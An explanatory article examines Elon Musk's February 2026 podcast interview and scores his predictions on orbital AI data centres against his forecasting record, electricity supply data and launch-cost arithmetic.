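# Elon Musk's February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison: what he claimed and how to check it

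## The interview and how to weigh its predictions

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, appeared in a podcast interview lasting two hours and 49 minutes on 5 February 2026. His interviewers were the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder and president of the payments company Stripe. Each released the conversation on his own show, Patel as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2026) and Collison as episode 21 of Cheeky Pint, *Elon Musk on Space GPUs, AI, Optimus, and his manufacturing method*. They talked in Texas about where AI computers will go if electricity runs short, and about nearly everything else that Musk's companies make or plan to make.

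Patel's version has eight chapters. In the first and longest, Musk argues for orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry AI chips, run on their own solar panels and exchange data by laser. The second covers Grok (the family of AI models from Musk's company xAI) and alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend). The next five cover xAI's business plan, Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, Chinese manufacturing, the lessons of running SpaceX, and DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting effort that Musk led in 2025. The last ten minutes return to space and to TeraFab, the very large chip factory that Musk proposes to build.

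Both hosts published transcripts, which match almost word for word. One small difference is in a sentence about SpaceX launching more AI than exists on Earth, which begins "If some of my predictions come true" in Patel's transcript, *Elon Musk*, and "If so many of my predictions come true" in Cheeky Pint's. Quotations here follow Patel's.

On Monday 2 February, three days before the release, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Elon Musk Joins SpaceX and xAI Businesses Into a Single Company, Pre-IPO* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the purchase came before a huge share offering SpaceX planned for later in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) broke the $1.25 trillion into $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI.

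SpaceX's coming public offering limited what Musk would say. When Collison asked why SpaceX might want public shareholders, Musk answered, "You can't hype companies that might go public", and changed the subject to physics. He also avoided Collison's later question about whether xAI and Tesla ought to merge too. The interview therefore has almost nothing on SpaceX's finances, but a great deal on how much computing Musk expects SpaceX to launch, which matters to shareholders at least as much. The shares began trading on 12 June and closed that day at $161.11, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion, according to Fortune. Future shareholders were among Musk's listeners, although none of this shows that he said things he did not believe. In May, R&D World pointed out that SpaceX was less confident about orbital computing in its filing for the offering, which carries legal liability, than Musk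 had been on the podcast.

### Units and terms

Engineers usually give the size of an AI data centre as the power it draws. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about one gigawatt of generating capacity, including power for cooling and networking and a reserve for maintenance. The United States uses about half a terawatt on average, and Patel put all the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 GW. "Gigawatts a year" means new capacity added each year, not energy consumed.

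Two more measures apply to satellites. Mass per kilowatt is how many kilograms a rocket must lift for each kilowatt delivered to the chips. Musk's working figure of 100 kilowatts per ton equals 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Launch price is the cost in dollars of putting one kilogram into orbit.

Training means building a model from data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding outputs that pass some check. Reward hacking occurs when the model passes the check without doing the task it was meant to test. Interpretability covers methods for reading what a model computes internally. "Digital human emulator" is Musk's term for AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer.

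### Turning a remark into a claim that can fail

Musk's best-known prediction in the interview is that space will soon be the cheapest place to run AI. To test it, a reader needs its exact wording, a quantity, a date and an outcome that would prove it wrong.

Musk's wording varies, but his timelines roughly agree. He told Patel that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" in "36 months or less. Maybe 30 months", and shortly afterwards that it would be "the most economically compelling place" in 36 months, "probably closer to 30". He had given 2 to 3 years in the merger statement, which Forrester (2026) reported that same week in *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) quotes another version, "within two years, maybe three".

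Other versions of the prediction make different claims. Fortune (2026) summarised Musk as predicting that AI will be mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade, which concerns where the computers sit as well as what they cost (the reporter was probably folding in a separate five-year forecast). In August, Musk wrote in a post reported by Webull that orbit would be "the only way to scale AI probably sometime in 2029", because of power shortages and permits on land. This is separate from the prediction about cost, because orbit could become cheaper while plenty of room remains on Earth, or become the only place left to expand and still cost more than the ground. Anyone scoring Musk in 2029 should hold him to his February wording and score the August prediction separately.

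Musk also gave no unit for "cheapest". A fair reading is the full cost of a given amount of computing over the life of the hardware, including chips and launch, for new capacity on a scale that a large customer could buy. One subsidised demonstration satellite should not count in his favour. Counting from publication, 30 months ends in August 2028 and 36 months in February 2029. The prediction has failed if a company that needs a large block of new AI capacity in February 2029 would still pay less for it on the ground.

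*When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?*, a question on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events, shows how precise such terms can be. Its rules count only equipment more than 100 kilometres up, only machine-learning work, and only facilities that have run continuously for at least 30 days. They count the power that the computing equipment draws, not the capacity of the solar panels. Otherwise, someone could reach ten gigawatts by launching panels with hardly any chips attached.

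The table puts the interview's dated predictions into this form, soonest first, with deadlines running from 5 February 2026.

| Prediction | Musk's words | Deadline | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips outrun the power to run them | "The chip output will exceed the ability to turn chips on" | End of 2026 | Operators can power nearly all the AI chips they receive |
| Digital human emulation | "I'd be surprised" if it "has not been solved" | End of 2026 | Ordinary computer work remains that no AI system can do |
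| China's electricity | "this year China will exceed three times US electricity output" | End of 2026 | China's 2026 output is less than three times the American total |
| Tesla's AI5 chip in production | "around the second quarter-ish of next year, hopefully" | Mid-2027 | No volume production by the end of June 2027 |
| Space is the cheapest place for AI | "36 months, but probably closer to 30 months" | August 2028, or February 2029 at the latest | New capacity at scale still costs less on the ground |
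| A million tons a year to orbit | "let's say three or four years from now" | February 2029 to February 2030 | SpaceX launches well under a million tons a year |
| Competitive Chinese chips | "pretty compelling chips in three or four years" | February 2029 to February 2030 | Buyers with a free choice still avoid Chinese chips |
| AI launched into orbit | "a few hundred gigawatts per year of AI in space" | February 2031 | Under 200 GW a year, or less than all the AI then running on Earth |
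| AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | "maybe in five or six years" | February 2031 to February 2032 | Musk gave no measure |

These predictions are not equally firm. Musk introduced the orbital cost prediction with "mark my words", but he mentioned the million tons a year after an "if", as an input to a calculation about chips. The forecast for 2031 combines two thresholds, and one could be met without the other. If data centres on Earth grow to 500 GW, SpaceX could launch 300 GW a year and still meet only one of them. Musk defined digital human emulation strictly, as doing anything a human with a computer can do, but his first example, customer service, is undemanding. A scorer has to decide beforehand which standard to apply, and the definition is fairer because it is how Musk explained the term. The prediction about the sum of human intelligence cannot be proved wrong as it stands,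 because nobody has a unit for measuring it.

Musk warned his hosts that many of his figures were very rough, and he mocked listeners who write in to say that a factor of two is really 0.8. That is fair, but some of his errors are much larger. He said that a millionth of the Sun's output would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity the world now generates, give or take a factor of ten. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. The world generates about 3.5 × 10¹² watts on average. The ratio is about 100 million, a thousand times his figure. The error weakens his own argument, so it looks more like carelessness than salesmanship, but it is a good reason to check his arithmetic.

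### The 50% rule and the record

Musk told Patel and Collison that he aims for deadlines at the 50th percentile, the earliest date he thinks he has an even chance of meeting, "which means that it'll be late half the time." He was talking about schedules for his engineers, but Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, quote a 2024 post in which he applied the same rule to his predictions generally. Taken at face value, the rule means that if 30 months is the even-odds date for the orbital forecast, it is more likely than not to come true within 36 months.

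It seems inconsistent with his advice at the end of the interview to err "on the side of optimism", even if that means being wrong, because optimists are happier. A forecaster who is deliberately optimistic will predict dates that are too early more than half the time.

Greenberg and M. searched X, Google and an AI research tool for Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed. They excluded trivial ones and ones he could easily make true himself, leaving 43. Seven of these (16%) came true on time, including 2 of 17 about Tesla and cars, 2 of 10 about SpaceX, and 2 of 6 about society at large. The only prediction about AI did not come true on time. If each of the 43 had been an independent coin toss, seven or fewer would have come true about once in 220,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence against Musk, because forecasts about the same product tend to fail together. The SpaceX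 record alone is much weaker evidence, since a forecaster who was right half the time would get two or fewer out of ten right about once in 18 tries.

*NYT Analysis*, a New York Times investigation by Grind, Ewing and colleagues, provided a far larger count in June 2026, just before the share offering. According to NDTV's summary, the reporters reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments over 15 years and found 602 business goals with a deadline. He met about 19% on time. Another 35% came late or never, 33% were too vague or too poorly documented to check, and 13% were not yet due. The 19% figure is harsher than it needs to be because the total includes goals that were not yet due or could not be checked. Among the goals the reporters could score, Musk met 35% on time (19 of every 54). Counting every uncheckable goal as a miss lowers that to 22%.

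The rate at which Musk meets his goals has also fallen, from nearly three-quarters of those he set in 2015 to fewer than half of those he set in 2020, according to The Daily Beast's account of the same data. The article also quotes the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, who called Musk "not too careful about how close his remarks are to the truth". The rate seems to have fallen because Musk promises more. FlowingData (2026) reports that over the past five years the number of goals he achieved each year hardly changed, while the number he announced kept growing.

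Self-driving cars are the standard example. In 2014 Musk was confident that within a year a Tesla would drive from highway on-ramp to exit with nobody touching the controls. In 2019 he felt "very confident" of robotaxis the next year, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*. SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* gives the goal as a million self-driving Teslas on the road by 2020. By June 2026 Tesla was offering driverless rides in parts of Texas. Manufacturing forecasts have also slipped. Wieczner (2018) reported that Tesla's output of the Model 3 in its first quarter on sale was 84% below Musk's prediction. At the shareholders' meeting she was covering, an investor asked Musk how reliable "Elon time" was, and her magazine counted at least 30 new predictions about timing.

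Musk's predictions about space have missed by longer. Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises* reports that SpaceX announced in 2016 that it would send an uncrewed capsule, Red Dragon, to Mars in 2018, with people to follow in the mid-2020s. Musk cancelled Red Dragon in 2017. In 2011 he had said that SpaceX could reach Mars in about ten years, or "worst case 15 to 20 years", so his worst case extends to 2031. Mars and the orbital data centres both depend on the Starship rocket, which Musk said was still not fully reusable at the time of the interview ("We haven't succeeded yet").

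His AI forecasts have less of a track record, partly because they are hard to score. Quartz reported that in 2024 he predicted AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within two years. Those two years have passed, but he had named no test for whether such AI had arrived.

There are reasonable arguments in defence of Musk's record. At a Tesla event in 2019, he said "Sometimes I'm not on time", followed by "But I get it done". The counts above can't test that defence because they don't separate predictions that came true late from those that never came true. Hudson Labs (2026) is more useful because it lists 151 predictions about Tesla since 2019 with the eventual date of each outcome, if there was one. Universe Magazine argues that unrealistic deadlines worked as pressure on SpaceX's staff and partners, and that Dragon, the capsule that first docked with the International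 Space Station in 2012, might otherwise have taken ten years to build. Greenberg and M. concede that journalists may record Musk's failures more eagerly than his successes, and that 16% could be a respectable score if the targets were hard enough. But they reject the excuse that his dates are only marketing or motivation, because he has said publicly how he wants people to read them.

A deadline Musk sets for one of his companies has perhaps a one-in-six to one-in-three chance of being met, as a starting estimate. The estimate for the orbital cost prediction should start near the bottom of that range or below it, because the prediction depends on rockets, satellites and chips all arriving on schedule, while most of his past goals concerned a single product. His record hardly matters for the claim about China's electricity output, because anyone can look up the figures.

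### Mowshowitz and "bounded distrust"

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, is the most thorough reply to the interview. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and thinks that machines able to replace people at any computer task would probably lead to everyone's death, so he reads Musk's ideas on alignment as an opponent. He lists the main points of the conversation in order, with his comments nested underneath. For the passages on what an AI should value, he quotes at length instead, because he could hardly believe what he was hearing.

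Quotation marks in the list indicate Musk's own words. The rest is paraphrase and needs some care. For example, Mowshowitz paraphrases Musk as saying that 20 to 30 Starships would put hundreds of gigawatts a year into orbit. In the transcript, Musk gives that number of ships in response to a question about 10,000 launches a year, enough for about 100 GW, and immediately adds that SpaceX will build more.

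He begins with a section on "bounded distrust", the idea that an unreliable speaker can still be informative to a listener who learns which kinds of statement the speaker distorts. He thinks Musk often says things that are plainly false, sometimes on purpose, and is least reliable about dates: "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing." He trusts Musk's other statements to varying degrees. He gives Musk a lot of credit for admitting that humans will not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He agrees that America should remove most barriers to generating more electricity. He more or less accepts the plan for training robots through practice in real and simulated settings, though he doesn't see why Musk would have an edge in it. He also calls Musk's restraint about SpaceX's finances admirable.

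Mowshowitz's overall verdict on Musk is negative. He says Musk is "more confused than ever about alignment", still makes false statements deliberately, and can't be trusted to be either sound in judgement or candid about the orbital plans. But he grants that Musk gets many very important things right, that some of his false beliefs are useful to him, and that his methods have built great companies. He attributes this success to Musk's attention to what matters, command of detail and refusal to quit, along with a good deal of luck.

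Greenberg and M. say that a prediction from Musk should move a listener's estimate, but not by much. That is a better rule for his dates than "It means nothing." If someone meets a fifth or a third of very ambitious deadlines, his predictions are informative, especially when hardly anyone else would have given the project any chance by that date.

### What bettors thought of the orbital claim

Mowshowitz replied "No" to the forecast that space would be cheapest within 36 months, then cited the prediction market Manifold at 19%. Manifold's traders use play money to buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The price when he wrote, 19%, is well under the 50% or more that Musk's rule implies and close to SpaceX's hit rate in the count by Greenberg and M.

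Manifold traders also gave a 5% chance that at least 1% of all data centre capacity would be in orbit by the end of 2028, a 25% chance that orbital data centres would bring in $100 million or more a year by the end of 2029, and a 35% chance that a 100-megawatt facility would be working in space before 2031.

The 100-megawatt price is hard to reconcile with Musk's five-year forecast. Traders thought it more likely than not that nobody would have a facility of even 100 megawatts (0.1 gigawatts) working in orbit by the end of 2030, but Musk expects SpaceX to be launching a few hundred gigawatts a year only weeks later.

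## Whether electricity will run short before chips

Patel began the interview by objecting that energy makes up only 10–15% of a data centre's cost, so putting data centres in orbit for the free sunlight would save little. Musk answered that he was worried about getting the electricity at all. He said chip output is growing "pretty much exponentially", while electricity output outside China is more or less flat.

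In Patel's transcript, Musk goes on to argue that nobody can fix this quickly. He said a utility spends a year studying a large new connection. A company can build its own gas plant next to the data centre, but the turbines "are sold out through 2030". He said only three firms in the world cast the blades and vanes, the shaped metal parts that hot gas flows past, and a buyer can get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner. Solar panels would avoid the turbine queue, but Musk put the import tariffs at "several hundred percent" and called American production "pitiful", so he sees space as the remaining option.

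Patel replied that a terawatt of solar power would take about 1% of US land, which is roughly right. Panels that average 25% of their rated output would need a total rating of 4 TW. Fitting them on 1% of the land (about 91,000 square kilometres) would require 44 watts per square metre, towards the upper end for a modern solar farm. A looser layout might take 1.5%, or about half of Nevada. Collison argued more modestly that Texas and Nevada have plenty of private land, so private power plants or home-made panels could at least supply the next two of xAI's giant Colossus data centres.

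Musk conceded that solar on Earth "is a good way to go" for anyone with time to find land, get permits and pair the panels with batteries. Neither side thinks the Earth is about to run out of sunlight or land, so their disagreement over the next few years is about how quickly solar can be built there.

### How much power a chip needs

Musk was scornful of people who calculate the size of the power plant they need by multiplying a chip's power rating by the number of chips. His figure of one gigawatt for 330,000 GB300 chips is rounded up from xAI's own estimate of 300 megawatts for every 110,000, or 2.7 kilowatts each. The estimate includes an extra 40% for cooling on the hottest hour of the year in Memphis and another 20–25% so that some generators can go offline for servicing.

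Dividing out those two allowances leaves about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 1.4 kilowatts, leaving only 0.2 for its share of the other processors, storage and networking, which is tight. The research group Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 2.5 to cover the whole facility, which would give 3.5 kilowatts. Musk's multiplier is just under 2. Epoch AI based its figure on an earlier generation of servers, so it may not fit the GB300 exactly, but Musk was not overstating the requirement.

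But his figure is for the generating capacity a site needs, not the energy it will use. Cooling at an efficient large site adds perhaps 10–20% over a year, far less than it adds on the hottest afternoon. A site on the grid also shares reserve generators with the grid's other customers, so the extra 20–25% for reserves applies mainly to companies that generate their own power.

### Chip growth against new power plants

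Musk is right that chip output is growing exponentially. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Electricity demand grows more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third.

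These figures allow a rough estimate for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW. The world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so if efficiency everywhere improved by a third, as it did at OpenAI, the power requirement rose by 17 GW that year, from about 13 GW. If 2.5 times as much computing power is sold in 2026 as in 2025, and efficiency again improves by a third, the new chips will need nearly 1.9 times as much power as those added in 2025, or roughly 30 GW. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of AI computing since 2022 at 72%. At that share, new demand in the United States would be some 22 GW, more than 4% of the country's average use.

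The other half of the claim, that electricity output is flat, is overstated. American output barely changed for more than a decade, but it grew by 2–3% a year in 2024 and 2025. At the start of 2026, developers told the federal Energy Information Administration that they planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity during the year. About half of that was solar and more than a quarter was batteries, which generate no electricity, so the average output would be nearer 20 GW. That would roughly meet the new chips' needs if every project opened on time, no old plant closed and nobody else used more electricity, but none of those conditions is likely to hold.

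Musk has identified a real constraint on electricity supply, though it isn't fixed. Mowshowitz objects that flat power output is "a policy choice". He says America builds few power plants because of its regulations and because, until recently, few customers wanted more power. Musk could accept this and still say that policy won't change before the chips arrive.

### Turbines, and how xAI got its gigawatt

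The turbine queue is about as long as Musk said. GE Vernova, one of the three big manufacturers, entered 2026 with orders and reservations for roughly 80 GW of gas turbines and planned to make about 20 GW a year, so a new customer faced a wait of around four years. But turbines are "sold out" only for new customers. The manufacturers are still delivering to those who ordered earlier, and some of those machines will power data centres.

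Blades also don't limit every kind of gas plant. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, Bu Shuqing's summary of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant, lists scarce gas turbines among the causes of delay, but also describes many orders for on-site generators at Caterpillar and Bloom Energy. Caterpillar's gas engines use pistons, and Bloom's fuel cells produce electricity chemically, so neither needs cast blades. Musk said SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make the blades themselves, but gave no date.

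xAI's experience supports both sides. Musk described getting a gigawatt running for Colossus 2 as a string of "miracles in series". The company ganged together many turbines, ran into permit trouble in Tennessee, built the plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back across the border. (Residents and environmental groups had objected that xAI was running turbines at the first Colossus before it held air permits for them, so the trouble was partly over whether it could start without one.) Difficult as it was, it worked. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 in September as the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Musk's best evidence that power on the ground is hard to get is also evidence that a determined company can get it.

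### Solar tariffs and the 100-gigawatt target

Asked whether Colossus would have run on solar power without the tariffs, Musk said that using solar would have been much easier. He put the tariffs at "several hundred percent", which is right for some countries. The main anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties that the United States set in 2025 came to about 375% for Thailand and 395% for Vietnam, but only about 34% for Malaysia. Importers can therefore still get panels, though at a higher price, and developers planned to install some 43 GW of large-scale solar in 2026 with the duties in force. Musk was also right that domestic production was small, since American factories could make only a few gigawatts of silicon cells a year when he spoke.

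Musk said that SpaceX and Tesla both have "a mandate to get to 100 gigawatts a year of solar", making everything from the raw materials to the finished cell. It isn't clear from the interview whether he meant 100 GW each or between them. He gave no deadline there and no figures for output so far, saying only that both companies were expanding as fast as they could. A fair measure of progress would be the gigawatts of finished cells they make and ship in a year, excluding factory floor space, equipment orders and panels assembled from imported cells.

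The target is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. At Patel's 25% average output, 100 GW of new panels a year would supply 25 GW of continuous power on the ground, given enough batteries. That is slightly more than the estimate above for all the AI chips reaching the United States in 2026. If Musk meets his target, the remaining obstacles to solar-powered data centres on Earth will be land, permits and batteries, not panels. He would reply that the same cells yield about five times as much in orbit, but that is an argument about cost and doesn't show that power on the ground has run out.

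### Chips in warehouses

Musk worded his prediction for the end of 2026 in several ways. The mildest version was a guess that owners of large clusters would start to find they couldn't turn on all their chips. The strongest was that the world would produce more chips than it could power. He also said that chips would be "piling up", which fits either version.

Amazon provides the best evidence for Musk's claim. In October, Business Insider reported on internal emails from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. According to *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), AWS expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and a further $3 billion each month "for the foreseeable future". Some sites had room for the racks but not enough power to run them, so the racks went into intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing them.

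Amazon disputes what this means. A spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice", according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that he also denied that the company as a whole lacks a plan for installing them. AWS used to take ownership of a rack only when it reached the data centre. It now takes ownership earlier, so Amazon's books include hardware that its suppliers would once have held.

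If a rack of 72 chips costs around $4 million, August's $5 billion bought about 90,000 chips, which would need roughly 250 megawatts by Musk's estimate. 龙 (Long Yue), in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*, cites an industry count of 13.9 GW of Amazon data centres in operation and another 44 GW in development. The emails don't show how many of the racks delivered in August went into storage, but even all of them together would need less than 2% of the power capacity that Amazon already operates.

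Some storage is also normal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months between the sale of a chip and its first use. If 2026 sales amount to 30 GW, a four-month lag would leave 10 GW of chips in transit, in warehouses or waiting for installation, even with unlimited electricity. Nor can the gap between Epoch AI's 30 GW for chips sold through 2025 and Patel's 20–25 GW for the world's AI computing be read as a count of chips stranded without power, because Epoch AI includes recent sales and assumes that every chip runs at full power. A real pile-up would lengthen the lag, but nobody has published evidence of that.

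Bryant reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts see the same problem as Amazon's staff. They think more chips are already being produced than there are places to put them, and they expect that by 2028 American developers will lack about a third of the power that forecast chip sales require. Nvidia warned investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results. Bryant also estimates that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion in assets they have not yet put to use, though not all of these assets are necessarily chips.

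Companies still can't get enough chips, which is evidence against the stronger prediction. Amazon started taking racks early because it feared that scarce hardware would go to someone else, a fear it would have had little reason for if chips were in surplus. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) reports that the stated limit on Amazon's own AI chip is manufacturing capacity at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The price of renting Nvidia's B200 rose about 40% between January and October, to $6.01 an hour. That increase could come from a shortage of chips with the power to run them, as Musk's supporters can argue, but it could also come from a shortage of chips themselves or from booming demand. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, is growing much faster than supply.

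Musk deserves credit for his milder prediction, made in February, that big operators would have trouble powering their chips by the end of the year. By August, the largest cloud company was having that trouble. His stronger prediction remains unproven, and it is false if operators are running nearly all the chips they receive, allowing for normal delivery times.

### Energy or connections

Most of the delays reported in 2026 came from difficulty getting power to particular buildings. At an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, that could grow to 20 buildings, the grid operator could supply only eight for now, according to The Information. An internal AWS dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" tracks transmission bottlenecks, demands to cut consumption at busy times, and contracts under which Amazon loses its grid allocation if a project runs late. AWS is so short of plumbers and electricians in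 west Texas that it is paying to house workers for the two or three years a project takes.

Local opposition adds to the delay. Uko (2026), in *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*, reports roughly 100 proposed bans and a $1 billion fund that Amazon hopes will win communities over. Half of the large projects announced this year have not broken ground, according to one count that Bryant cites, and first-time developers lead nearly half of the American pipeline by capacity. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, describes an International Energy Agency report as concluding that power production and distribution are keeping up, but only barely.

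Musk explained why energy and connections are different problems. He said the United States can generate over 1,000 GW at peak but uses 500 GW on average, so robots and cars that charge at night could draw on another 500 GW. His 1,000 GW figure is closer to the total capacity of all power plants than to peak demand, which has reached a record of about 760 GW, but the grid does have spare capacity. A data centre could also use some of it if it agreed to cut back during the few busiest hours of the year and the local lines could carry the power.

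Companies have found partial ways round the queue. They have ordered on-site generators, and BloombergNEF suggests replacing old chips in existing buildings with newer ones that do more work per watt. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) describes how the chipmaker SambaNova sells air-cooled racks that fit into telecoms and shared data centres. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, rents out computing capacity at high prices. None of these adds hundreds of gigawatts, but buyers can use them in 2026 or 2027, before orbital data centres are an option.

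Musk's best answer is that a delay never ends if demand keeps growing faster than construction. If the power needed for chip sales nearly doubles each year, demand would soon exceed what the power industry can build, because a plant or a transmission line takes several years. Morgan Stanley forecasts a one-third gap in 2028, when Musk's 30 months run out, so buyers may well still be waiting for power on the ground. A shortage would raise what they are willing to pay for computing anywhere that has power, but it would not make satellites cheap, and Musk predicted that by then space would be the cheapest place for AI.

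## What a kilowatt of computing costs in orbit

If Patel is right that energy is only 10–15% of a data centre's cost, free sunlight can cut that cost by at most 10–15%. Musk's answer was about the supply of electricity, but his prediction that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" is about cost, so Patel's objection still applies.

### How much orbit could save

Energy's share may be even smaller than Patel said. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt American data centre at $8.5 billion a year, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Epoch assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of full power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those figures, the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and pays $590 million for them, or 7% of the total.

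That is the price of grid power, which Musk expects to run short. Forethought estimates that power from a private plant with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine would cost $128 per megawatt-hour, which would raise energy's share to about 10%. With solar and batteries alone, the price would be $463 and the share nearly 30%, although Forethought assumes the whole plant is written off after five years.

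A satellite also doesn't need a building, land or a substation. But it needs the same servers, which make up 60% of the total cost, according to Epoch AI. Even if satellites and launches were free, orbit could save at most 40%.

At today's chip prices, no location could be "by far the cheapest" place to put computers. Musk's best reply is that chips won't stay so expensive. He told Patel that the world would have to make many more of them and "make them much cheaper". If servers fell to a tenth of their present price, everything else would make up 87% of the cost on the ground, and location would matter far more.

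### Musk's factors of five and ten

Musk said that a solar panel produces about five times as much power in space as on the ground, and he is right. Manufacturers rate panels under sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. Patel's figure for a panel on the ground is an average of 25% of its rating, which is equivalent to constant sunlight of 250 watts per square metre. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so a satellite whose orbit keeps it in the sun 95% of the time receives an average of about 1,290, or 5.2 times as much.

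The advantage of putting a solar panel in orbit depends on the ground site used for comparison. At a very good site, where panels average 32% of their rated output, a panel in orbit produces only four times as much energy. Google's researchers estimate that it produces up to eight times as much as a panel at middle latitudes.

Radiation also wears out cheap silicon cells. Forethought assumes they lose 8% of their output a year, so after five years they produce 66% of what they did when new. A satellite that must deliver full power at the end of its life needs about 50% more panels, and the advantage over the ground shrinks to a factor of about 3.4.

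Musk then doubled his factor, saying "it's 10 times cheaper because you don't need any batteries". This is in the right range for the equipment alone, according to Forethought's estimates. One kilowatt of continuous power costs $5,590 from the plant with gas backup and $20,307 from solar and batteries. The same power from an array like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites costs $1,198, which is cheaper by a factor of 4.7 than the plant with gas backup and 17 than solar and batteries.

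But that array weighs 17.6 kilograms and has to be launched. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) cites SpaceX's published price for its Falcon 9 rocket, $74 million for up to 22 tons, or about $3,360 a kilogram. At that price the launch adds $59,000, and power in orbit costs nearly 11 times as much as power from the gas-backed plant. Musk made his claim conditional on access to space becoming cheap, so testing it requires working out how cheap launch has to be.

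Forethought puts the break-even launch price for the power supply alone at $250 a kilogram. That figure compares purchase prices and ignores lifespan, though the array in orbit lasts about five years and a power plant on the ground lasts much longer. Epoch AI accounts for lifespan by charging 24% of the price of servers and 13% of the price of buildings to each year, which covers wear and the cost of capital. Applying those rates to the array and the plant, respectively, lowers the break-even price to roughly $100 a kilogram.

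### The break-even test

A full comparison has to include the rest of the satellite. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reduces it to one condition for orbit to compete:

(launch price + build cost) × mass per kilowatt + data links + operations ≤ ground infrastructure

Launch price and build cost are in dollars per kilogram, and the mass is that of the whole satellite. The other terms are in dollars per kilowatt. Ground infrastructure means the building, cooling and electrical equipment. Neither side includes the chips, because an operator has to buy them either way.

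Turyshev estimates that a satellite would need 34 to 59 kilograms of mass per kilowatt of computing. Solar panels account for 16.9, radiators for 12.5, and structure, thrusters, shielding and everything else for between 5 and 30. His worked example uses 40. Industry guides put ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite could cost at most $250 to $1,000 a kilogram. Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Data links and operations lower the limit by $25 a kilogram for every $1,000 they cost per kilowatt.

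The lower end of his range is more realistic. Epoch AI separately estimates a typical building cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computer hardware. The remaining $14 billion works out to $14,000 per kilowatt, which gives an allowance of $350 per kilogram.

Turyshev's condition also leaves out electricity and how long the equipment lasts. A ground site has to buy electricity, which favours orbit, but its buildings outlast several generations of chips, while a satellite's panels and radiators are lost along with its chips. Epoch AI's yearly percentages can account for both differences. On the ground, 13% of $14,000 plus $590 for electricity comes to about $2,400 a year. A satellite operator who has to recover 24% a year can spend $10,000 per kilowatt for the same yearly cost, which brings the allowance at 40 kilograms per kilowatt back to $250 per kilogram. Adding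 staff, maintenance and taxes on the ground would raise the allowance, though not above about $350.

### Ten kilograms or forty

Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt is a quarter of the one in Turyshev's example. The table shows how much an operator could then spend per kilogram on building and launching a satellite, before paying for data links and operations.

| Ground infrastructure per kW | At 10 kg/kW (Musk) | At 20 kg/kW | At 40 kg/kW (Turyshev) |
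|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| $14,000 | $1,400 | $700 | $350 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

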